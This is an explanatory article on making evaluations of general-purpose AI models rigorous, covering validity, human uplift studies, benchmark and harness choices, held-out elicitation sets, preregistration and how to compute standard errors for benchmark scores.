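# How to make evaluations of general-purpose AI models rigorous: statistics, uplift studies and documentation

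## What makes an evaluation of a general-purpose AI model rigorous?

An evaluation of an AI model is an empirical test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how it affects the work of people who use it. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. The term comes from the EU AI Act, and researchers also use "foundation models" or "frontier models" to mean roughly the same thing. An evaluation is rigorous to the degree that its result supports the claim people want to base on it. Many published results fall short. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe that developers' reports on their models often omit basic details of method.

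Important decisions depend on evaluation results, and *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had written safety policies under which a model's performance in evaluations determines the safeguards it needs. Sixteen companies promised in spring 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether their models had crossed them. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate GPAI models that present systemic risk, such as the risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, and a Code of Practice details these duties. A bad result could plausibly lead the EU's AI Office to demand safeguards, order a model off the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues warn in *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) that benchmarks that miss what matters for safety could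 lead regulators to trust an unsafe system or restrict a safe one.

### The parts of a test

A common form of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (called items) with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, consists of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly.

The grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether an answer counts as right. A program can grade multiple-choice items just by comparing letters, but grading free-text answers requires judgement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one way to automate that judgement, in which a language model marks each answer against a rubric written by domain experts. The institute then calibrates the marks against scores from human experts.

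The harness is the setup around the model, made up of the prompts, the tools, the memory handling and the loop that runs the model through a task. It can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may finish a long task in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. Evaluators therefore adjust prompts, tools and settings until the model shows the capability they want to measure, a process called elicitation.

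Unlike a benchmark, a human uplift study involves people using the model. Researchers give some participants access to a model, usually by random assignment, and compare their performance on a task with that of a control arm, the participants who work without the AI under study and often have only internet search. The word "uplift" causes some confusion. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that the UK institute applies it to help with harmful tasks, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the improvement from one model version to the next. In the broad sense, an uplift study measures any effect of AI access on human performance, including a zero or negative one.

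The best practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, does not cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or agentic evaluations, in which a model works through long tasks with tools. But it says that many of its practices also apply to agentic evaluations.

Uplift studies take much longer to run than benchmarks. The AI Security Institute estimates that it can complete automated tests within a few days, while its most intensive tier of testing, which can include an uplift study, may take several weeks. When a model is close to release, a benchmark score may be the only evidence available, and people may be tempted to draw conclusions from it that only an uplift study could support.

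### From a score of 80% to a novice in a laboratory

Suppose a developer gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, each with four options. The model answers 160 correctly (80%), and the developer concludes that it could help a novice carry out experiments. That may well be true, but whether it follows from the score depends on four properties of the evaluation.

Internal validity is the degree to which a result is true of the test setting and not produced by a flaw in method. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 200-question test, but 40 of the questions were in its training data and it recalled those answers. It then got 120 of the other 160 right, or 75%, so the reported score overstates its skill by five points. Errors in the answer key would also distort the score, and the phrasing of the questions could too. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which changes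 to the wording or structure of questions produced substantially different results, and other work that found noisy scores on GPQA across ten runs of the same test. To support the 80% score, the developer would have to look for leaked questions, check the answer key, vary the wording and repeat the run.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct, the capability or property it claims to measure. Here the construct is skill in guiding somebody through an experiment, but the questions test the narrower skill of picking the right answer out of four. Part of the score may be luck. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.80, so *k* is about 0.73. More important, a novice in a laboratory doesn't have four options to choose from. Kelly and colleagues distinguish two faults of this kind. Construct underrepresentation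 means that a measure covers only part of the capability, as when the questions test facts but not troubleshooting. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the capability affects the score, such as fluent prose that impresses a grader.

Salaudeen and colleagues scored, subjectively by their own account, how well GPQA, an existing benchmark, supports three claims of increasing breadth. They judged that good performance mostly supports the narrowest claim, that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences GPQA covers. They wanted more evidence, such as open-ended questions and further fields, for the claim about specialised science in general. They found the claim that the model has general reasoning ability largely unsupported. The biology developer's claim resembles the broader ones. Supporting it would require free-text questions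 about experiments that go wrong, confirmation from laboratory scientists that such problems are what stops novices, and ideally evidence that models with higher scores give better help in the lab.

A test score can also be stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a score above 60% as only minor evidence that it has that skill. The reasoning is that answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than assisting with real techniques, so a model that fails the test would presumably fail at the harder task too, but passing leaves open whether it could do that task. A score of 80% would therefore give the developer a reason to test further.

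External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. A novice using a model has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand, and an automated test that only feeds questions to a model captures none of this. Paskov and colleagues criticise the external validity of Meta's safety testing of Llama 3. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove the safeguards with further training, so they argue that the result was a poor guide to real-world risk. The AI Security Institute concedes that its automated tests do not mirror real use, and advises against making strong claims from such tests alone.

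The direct way to establish external validity is to test novices in a laboratory. In a trial described by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, researchers randomly divided 153 novices into a group with language models and a group with only the internet, and both groups worked on basic molecular biology tasks for eight weeks. There were signs that the models helped with individual steps, but they had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks combined, which surprised many experts. This should make the developer cautious but doesn't refute the claim, because a trial can miss a modest effect and this one tested models from mid-2025.

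Reproducibility is whether others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. To reproduce the biology score, another team would need the questions, the exact model version, the prompts, the grader and the budget the model was given. The budget is easy to overlook, but OpenAI cites a UK evaluation of hacking skills in which performance rose by up to 59% when evaluators raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information, since published questions can end up in training data and questions about dangerous biology may themselves be hazardous. A reproducible score can still be misleading, because a second team that ran the leaked questions on the same model would get 80% again.

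Researchers divide these concepts differently. Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity, whereas Kelly and colleagues separate the two and add a category for statistical problems, such as samples that are too small. Separating them seems more useful here because the remedies differ. Better questions could fix the developer's construct problem but would still leave the novice out.

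### Where the recommendations came from

All four ideas are much older than GPAI models, but in 2024 Paskov and colleagues argued that nothing held evaluations of these models to them. In a working paper, the four researchers (three at RAND, a non-profit policy research institute, and one at the organisation Interface) complained that evaluations were gaining weight in law and policy while "no standards exist to date to promote their quality or legitimacy". They asked for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. By portability they meant that different institutions should be able to run the same evaluation easily on their own machines.

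To achieve this, the paper proposed a taskforce of independent experts inside the bodies that the AI Act established. The taskforce would publish updated standards regularly, for instance every twelve months, vet outside evaluators, and audit evaluations before and after a model's release. The paper acknowledges that extra procedure might drive evaluators away from a field already short of talent, and that the mere existence of standards might persuade people that someone was managing the risks.

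*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the Forum's member firms. It advises evaluators to consult specialists in the risk at hand, to test the deployed system with its safeguards as well as the bare model, and to try several wordings of each prompt. It also recommends considering marginal risk, meaning what a system adds to the tools people already have. In the biology developer's case, a novice with a search engine might find many of the same answers, so only the help beyond that counts. As a compromise on disclosure, the brief suggests publishing some test items and keeping the rest hidden. The advice is sensible but general, and it does not cover how many items a test needs or how to calculate a margin of error.

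RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, by Patricia Paskov, Michael J. Byun, Kevin L. Wei and Toby Webster, published on 1 May 2025, gives a fuller list of practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Some of its suggestions concern benchmarks, some concern human uplift studies, and others may apply to many types of evaluation. RAND grouped them by stage of the evaluation life cycle: design, implementation, execution and documentation. In the biology example, design would roughly mean deciding what the questions should measure, implementation writing them and building the harness, execution running the model, and documentation reporting what happened. RAND wrote for providers of models with systemic risk, outside evaluators, academic researchers, and policymakers who have to judge the quality of an evaluation.

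McCaslin and colleagues took up several of these ideas. They credit Paskov, Byun and colleagues with a checklist for rigorous capability evaluations, apparently this compilation or a close companion to it, and name some of its measures:

- Pre-registering the analysis. The biology developer would record how to calculate and interpret the score before seeing any answers, and could not decide afterwards that 80% was the mark of a helpful model.
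- Specifying prompting techniques and compute budgets, since the same model can score differently under different ones.
- Providing comparative baseline scores. A reader can make little of 80% without knowing how novices, experts or earlier models do on the same 200 questions.

They also cite the same group on the number of items, which affects whether a test has adequate statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists), and on the choice of sample questions, which mislead readers if they are unrepresentative. By the group's definition, which they quote, an uplift study measures the effect of a model "relative to status quo tools (e.g. internet search)", so the method includes the Forum's idea of marginal risk.

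### Old methods and a moving target

RAND borrowed its practices from fields including machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology. McCaslin and colleagues cite as precedents the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, preregistration in the social sciences, and the reproducibility checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2019. Kelly and colleagues note, however, that large replication efforts in psychology reproduced fewer than half of published findings, and they cite a study that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles even in fields that require authors to share data and code. But they also cite evidence that journals that require data sharing publish more reproducible results, which is some reason to think that the borrowed practices help.

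These methods transfer awkwardly to AI because most of them assume that the thing under test stays the same. A clinical trial tests the same drug that pharmacists later sell, but a developer may update a model halfway through a study, change its prompts or release a new variant, which makes it unclear which treatment the participants received. Researchers can pin one version for the whole study, as Kelly and colleagues recommend, but the result then describes a model that people may no longer use. In the laboratory trial, for example, participants worked in the summer of 2025, METR's account appeared in February 2026, and METR calls the result a mid-2025 snapshot. People also grow more practised with AI, and a control group today can use chatbots that did not exist when the researchers wrote the protocol. Benchmarks age too, because the longer their questions circulate, the more likely they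 are to appear in training data.

Paskov and colleagues concluded in 2024 that rigid standards could do harm and that any standard would need regular revision. That seems right for advice about particular prompts, harnesses or budgets, which the next model release can make obsolete. It applies much less to writing down the claim, the test conditions and the planned analysis before the first run, because that works the same way for any model.

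## What should be decided before a benchmark is run?

Two guides from 2026 take evaluators through these decisions in roughly the same order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first, a draft numbered AI 800-2, in January. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March and listed the draft's three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published the second, *Best Practice*, in July. It builds on NIST's draft but is for outside evaluators, who often run benchmarks that other people made.

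Both guides are voluntary, and both have evaluators start from the purpose of the test and then weigh comparability between models, closeness to real use, and cost. NAAIMES doesn't cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results, whereas the NIST guide has a separate part on analysis. NAAIMES also explicitly leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should put first, which is a serious gap, since many of its readers will be in that position.

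### The purpose

An evaluator has to know why they are testing a model before they can choose even the way of counting successes. Suppose two models each attempt 200 tasks five times. Model A solves the same 140 tasks every time and always fails the other 60. Model B has a 70% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Three reasonable ways of scoring them give very different pictures:

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
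| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all attempts | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 70% | 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵) |
| Success in all five attempts | 70% | 17% (0.7⁵) |

If the concern is that criminals will use the model to break into computers, the middle row matters most, because a criminal can keep trying until something works. For a firm that wants to leave the model unsupervised, the bottom row matters most. Cost can matter too, and OpenAI suggests considering the expected cost of each success in reports. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts, at $20 an attempt, costs $400 per success on average, which some attackers would be willing to pay.

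Researchers at Princeton think NIST's draft puts too little emphasis on the difference between models A and B. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which for the researchers includes consistency between runs, improved only marginally. They want NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside capability and to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They say the draft presents the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may do better. Even if they do, an average still can't distinguish the two kinds of model, as the table shows.

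### The construct

Once evaluators know the purpose, they need an operational definition of the construct, one precise enough that they know what to count. "Skill in guiding a novice through an experiment" is too vague for this, so the biology developer might define it as the share of free-text questions about failed experiments for which the model's answer gives the cause and a fix that works.

NAAIMES also asks evaluators to state what the definition excludes and to measure its components separately. The developer's definition excludes hands-on technique and reading photographs of results. Its two components are diagnosis and repair, and a single score for both could hide the fact that a model finds the cause but suggests a useless remedy. NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading may draw evaluators towards constructs that a machine can score easily. That may be why the developer chose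 multiple-choice questions.

Many benchmarks have problems at this stage. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that weaknesses in definitions, tasks and scoring often undermined the claims that researchers based on them. BetterBench's developers had already applied their 2024 framework to 24 benchmarks and found large differences in quality. The framework focuses on what benchmark developers control, so a benchmark could do well on it and still be wrong for a particular purpose. Scores can still be meaningful when a benchmark defines vaguely what it measures, but its users then have to make their own case for what the scores show.

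DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST, illustrates the difficulty. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead says the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. (CAISSI is the new name of the NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2.) Scale ran about 30 models on the questions. The models' answers can show how accurate they are and how readily they respond to risky requests, but not how much more a novice could do with a model than without one.

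The choice of construct also determines which harms an evaluation can detect. Even a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if detecting it was not an objective. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society organisations criticise NIST's draft on this ground. The alliance had applied the draft guidance to several language models that recommended houses to potential buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure and why.

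The coalition asked NIST to recommend two tests for systems in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. The tests are for disparate treatment, where a model gives different outputs for identical inputs from people in different protected groups, and disparate impact, where outcomes differ between groups. The coalition also urged evaluators to involve legal and compliance staff, and to document whether a benchmark could detect such disparities.

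The letter seems right about objectives, because engineers can't work out from a benchmark's documentation which harms a housing authority must avoid. Some of its other requests, such as mandatory monitoring after deployment, go beyond what a voluntary guide to benchmarks can deliver. When NIST opened the consultation, it said it did not plan to publish the feedback, so its view of the letter may only become clear from the final version of the guide. In August it issued a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. A housing authority using it would decide for itself whether to make discrimination one of those objectives.

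### The benchmark

The evaluator can now look for a benchmark that fits. NAAIMES recommends surveying the public ones, writing down what each is supposed to measure, and reading some of the items by hand. Reading items is tedious, but it is probably the quickest way to check whether they match the benchmark's description. For example, a "laboratory skills" benchmark may consist mostly of questions about definitions.

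The first decision is which skills the benchmark should cover. If novices fail at cell culture, cloning and sterile technique, a benchmark with 190 questions on cloning and 10 on the rest mostly measures cloning. A varied set of questions also reduces the risk that a quirk shared by many of them distorts the score. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against reading too much into early results from its new testing programme because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

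Difficulty matters because a benchmark gives little information about models that get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too high for it to separate them. If the last three models scored 96%, 97% and 97%, a much better model could score at most three percentage points higher. On DualChem, models average about 50% and the best reach roughly 67%, which leaves room for both higher and lower scores. For a decision about safeguards, the ideal benchmark has many items near the level of skill at which the decision would change.

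The number of items in a benchmark limits how small a difference it can detect, and a power calculation shows how many items a given comparison needs. Evaluators should also check whether any items have leaked. Scale reduced the risk of leaks by keeping DualChem's data private.

### The human baseline

A human baseline, meaning people's score on the same items, is useful only if the developer collects it carefully. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist from measurement research and applied it to 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support robust comparisons, although developers often claim "super-human" performance.

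A human baseline should come from people who fit the claim being made. A claim that a model matches experts in molecular biology needs a baseline from practising molecular biologists, not chemistry students, and a claim about help for novices also needs a novice score. These people must answer the same questions as the model and be marked by the same rules. If the biologists had time for only 50 of the 200 questions, their score should be compared with the model's score on those 50. Time, tools and motivation also affect the baseline. A biologist with two minutes per question, no internet and no reason to try hard will do worse than the same biologist at work.

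A human baseline must also include enough people. Suppose a model scores 72%, and six biologists score 52%, 58%, 63%, 66%, 71% and 80%. The biologists' average is 65%, but because there are so few of them and their scores vary so much, the 95% confidence interval for the average biologist runs from about 55% to 75%. The model's score lies inside that interval, so the developer can't claim that the model beats the average biologist, even before allowing for uncertainty in the model's own score. One of the six also scored higher than the model, which the average doesn't show. Reports should give the number of people, their qualifications, the conditions they worked under and the spread of their scores as well as the average.

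### The protocol: identical conditions or the best conditions?

The protocol is the full procedure for running the test, including the prompts, the harness, the budget and the scoring. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which humans can solve every environment. The foundation measured 62.7% with its Standard harness, which it keeps neutral between providers, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text it can draw on at a given moment).

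The gap of 37 points came from the software around the model. OpenAI reports a similar but smaller effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, in simulated computer networks where models practise attacks. The model did better when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session and kept what was relevant to the task. Without that feature, a model may lose track of what it has already tried. In 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* already listed sensitivity to the evaluation setup among the basic difficulties of the field.

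The argument for reporting scores obtained under identical conditions is that a difference in scores then reflects the models and not their harnesses. Anyone who compared Astra's 99.9% with another model's score in the Standard harness would be comparing the harnesses as well as the models. METR uses identical conditions when it estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete. It uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch, and it reran models when it moved to new testing software.

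But identical conditions aren't always fair. A prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, and NAAIMES points out that a poor result with an unsuitable prompt shows little about what the model could do with a better one. This matters most for safety. If an evaluation tests whether a model can help somebody attack a power grid, a score of 62.7% is falsely reassuring when a capable user could build the harness that gives 99.9%.

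Testing every model under its best conditions raises the problem of unequal effort. A developer may spend months tuning a harness for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, so the comparison partly measures the tuning. As a compromise for comparisons, OpenAI suggests that evaluators choose a fixed set of standard harnesses in advance, aiming to give each system a reasonable chance. It also asks outside evaluators to run OpenAI's models at least once in Codex, its own coding tool, because users are likely to work with it. That is a reasonable minimum for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also suggests that Codex could serve as the shared harness for comparing coding systems, but this deserves more suspicion because a company's harness may suit its own models best.

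NAAIMES resolves much of the dispute by separating how a model produces answers from how the evaluator marks them. The evaluator should mark every model's answers in the same way. Prompts and settings should be identical when the purpose is to compare models, and adapted to each model when the purpose is to find out what it can do. An evaluator with enough resources should run both kinds of test and label the scores clearly, as the ARC Prize Foundation did.

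The budget also needs to be set carefully. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a post on a French-language security blog, gives an example from NIST's draft that limits an agent's input and output to 500,000 weighted tokens. A shared limit stops one model from beating another just by using more tokens. But if a model is still improving when it reaches the limit, OpenAI advises evaluators to call the score a lower bound.

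The protocol should also record who hosts the model, because some companies compress the models they host to save money, which can weaken them. It should state whether the evaluation tests the model or its safeguards, since a model with its safeguards on may refuse dangerous questions that it could answer. It should also require several attempts per item, because answers vary between runs even when evaluators set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

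### Elicitation as an experiment

Evaluators will underestimate a model if they stop adjusting the elicitation setup too early, and overestimate it if they adjust the setup to the same questions they use for the reported score.

The overestimate arises even when no adjustment helps. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 200 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. The scores will still vary by chance. Their standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the highest would on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, so an evaluator who picked that prompt would report roughly 85%, about five points too high. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because a model tends to miss the same hard questions whatever the prompt.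 But real tuning adds another source of error, because evaluators start writing instructions that correct the model's answers to particular questions they have seen it get wrong.

NAAIMES calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy, which draws on a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute, is to divide the items into three separate sets:

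- An exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, which evaluators use to try things by hand and see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set with 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts, tools and settings.
- An evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which they leave untouched until they have fixed every setting, and which alone supplies the reported score.

The tuning set and the evaluation set have to be independent. If four questions concern the same failed experiment, all four should go into the same set. Otherwise, the evaluator will tune on near-copies of the final test questions. An evaluator who dislikes the final score and then adjusts the prompt is also using the evaluation set for tuning.

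For a benchmark of 200 items this protection is expensive. The table shows the precision of a score of 80% under different splits, counting each item once:

| Exploratory / tuning / evaluation items | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 / 0 / 200 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| 4 / 146 / 50 | 5.7 points | ±11.1 points |
| 4 / 156 / 40 | 6.3 points | ±12.4 points |
| 4 / 50 / 146 | 3.3 points | ±6.5 points |

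With 50 evaluation items, a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 69% to 91%, which is too wide a range for many decisions. To get back to a standard error of 2.8 points while holding out only a quarter of the items, the developer would need 800 items in total instead of 200.

NAAIMES cautions that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is usually what matters. Someone with 5,000 items doesn't need to tune on 3,500 of them. The same reasoning may justify departing from the percentages for a small benchmark, as in the bottom row of the table. Fifty tuning items can reveal a broken prompt or a missing tool, but they can't reliably separate two prompts that differ by two points. Choosing the worse prompt lowers the score by only those two points, whereas a small evaluation set makes the final score noisy whichever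 prompt is chosen. If the developer expects large gains from a long search through many harnesses, a bigger tuning set is worth the loss of precision in the final score.

Evaluators can also run the exploratory items to check that the model performs roughly as well as its developer reports. A large shortfall may mean that the hosting company has misconfigured the model, and it is better to learn that before the main run.

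### Preregistration

The last step is to preregister these decisions along with the planned analysis. NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice but mentions it only in its glossary. There it describes a demanding version, in which evaluators review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start working with the model. Drafting the report early forces people to decide what a disappointing score would mean before they know whether they will get one.

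For the biology test, the developer might record that it will run one dated version of the model on the 50 evaluation questions, five times each, with no web access and a limit of 100,000 tokens per attempt. A language model will mark the answers against a rubric, and two biologists will mark a sample to check its marking. The score will be the average over all attempts. If the score is above 70%, the developer will plan a trial with novices. If it is below 40%, the developer will test again only when the tested model changes. If it is in between, the developer will write more questions.

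The record should also cover how problems during a run will be handled. Suppose the model answers 40 of the 50 questions correctly and six incorrectly, and the software crashes on the other four. The score is 80% if the developer counts crashes as failures and 87% (40 out of 46) if it drops them. Either rule may be defensible, but a developer who chooses after seeing both scores will be tempted to pick the more convenient one.

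A developer cannot specify in advance a prompt it has yet to discover, but it can preregister which settings it may change during elicitation, how much time and computing it will use, and when it will stop. It then records the final prompt and harness before it opens the evaluation set. If something unforeseen forces a later change, the developer can make it but should report it, along with the score under the original plan where possible.

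## How precise is a benchmark score?

The biology developer's test gives a single percentage. The model would have scored a little differently on another set of questions about failed experiments, and probably also on the same questions an hour later. A score is more precise the less it would vary for reasons like these. The developer can conclude little from an imprecise score, even if the rest of the test is sound. A precise score can still be wrong, for instance because the model cheated and the grader gave it credit.

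### The standard error

Most calculations of precision treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions that somebody could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out this approach for language models.

Suppose the model would answer a share *p* of the larger collection correctly, and each answer scores 1 or 0. With probability *p* the answer scores 1, which is 1 − *p* above the average. With probability 1 − *p* it scores 0, which is *p* below the average. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

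SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they use the observed score instead. For a score of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 percentage points. Such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus 5.6 points, or roughly 74% to 86%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions, or 792.

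Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets next to the score, together with the number of questions. He also notes that people often misapply the formula above, which is only for answers that are either right or wrong. Meta's report on Llama 3, for example, used it even where answers could earn partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide. The right calculation for partial credit uses the measured variance of the scores.

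The margin matters most near a threshold. The developer planned to start a trial with novices if the model scored above 70% on 50 questions. A score of 72% has a margin of up to 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 84%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a danger threshold of 25%, noting that few people would call a model at 24.9% harmless and one at 25.1% risky. If missing a capable model is worse than running an unnecessary trial, the developer could start the trial whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds 70%. With one run of 50 questions, any score above about 56% would then trigger the trial, so 50 questions are too few for this decision.

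The weakest part of this approach is the assumption that the questions are a random sample. Benchmark authors write the questions they can think of and often throw out the easy ones. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled but not for bias in what the authors chose to ask, so for any claim that goes beyond the benchmark, it is best to treat the interval as the minimum uncertainty.

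### More questions or more runs

Some of a score's variation comes from the choice of questions and some from the model's inconsistency. For each question, *x* is the chance that the model answers correctly on a given run. *B* is the variance of *x* between questions. *W* is the average of *x*(1 − *x*), which measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary between runs. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of *x*.

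The two models from the scoring example, which both averaged 70%, are the extreme cases. Model A always solved the same 140 of the 200 tasks, so all its variance is between tasks (*B* = 0.21, *W* = 0). Model B had a 70% chance of solving each task, so all its variance is between runs (*B* = 0, *W* = 0.21). After one run each, both scores have a standard error of 3.2 points.

Whether further runs help depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report numbered AI 800-3, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions of this kind that could have been in the benchmark. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variances of the average score are:

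- Benchmark accuracy: *W*/(*nK*)
- Generalized accuracy: (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

Extra runs can make *W*/*K* as small as the evaluator likes, but they don't change *B*, because asking the same questions again gives no information about questions that aren't in the test. The table shows this for a model that scores 80% on 198 questions, with *B* = 0.10 and *W* = 0.06.

| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
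| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.74 points | 2.84 points |
| 5 | 0.78 points | 2.38 points |
| 20 | 0.39 points | 2.28 points |
| 100 | 0.17 points | 2.25 points |

Five runs of 198 questions produce 990 answers. If the developer instead asked 990 different questions once each, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be 1.27 points. Adding new questions is therefore better than repeating old ones unless it takes much more work, which it may if an expert needs a day to write each question. Miller suggests adding runs only until *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*. In his example, where the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs give a variance a third lower than one run does, and four runs give a variance half as large, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

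A common mistake is to treat all 990 answers from the repeated runs as independent. The developer would then get a standard error of 1.27 points for generalized accuracy instead of the correct 2.38.

A company that reruns a fixed test after every update to see whether its model has got worse needs to know the model's benchmark accuracy. The biology developer needs to know generalized accuracy, since novices' experiments will go wrong in ways that the test doesn't cover. Evaluators often don't state which they are estimating. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows on GPQA-Diamond that the ordinary formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much wider ones than necessary for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the variation between questions. Two models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

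Miller advises against removing *W* by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always give its most likely answer. Imagine a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1. Temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, so *W* disappears but *B* triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The score is no more precise than a single run was before, and repeated runs can no longer improve it. The change can also bias the score. If the chances had varied evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average would have risen from 67% to 75%.

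Answers can also vary at temperature zero, and a fixed random seed doesn't always prevent this, as Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) note in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*. They think the time and cost of repeated runs partly explain why few benchmark studies quantify uncertainty. A sounder shortcut is to score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which removes *W* without changing the model's behaviour. This works only when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

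### Questions that come in groups

The formula for the standard error holds only if the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the developer writes five questions about each of 40 failed experiments. A model that misunderstands an experiment will probably miss several of the questions about it, so the 200 questions contain less information than questions about 200 different experiments would.

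To correct for this, Miller uses the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i* and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If the model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If its answers within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

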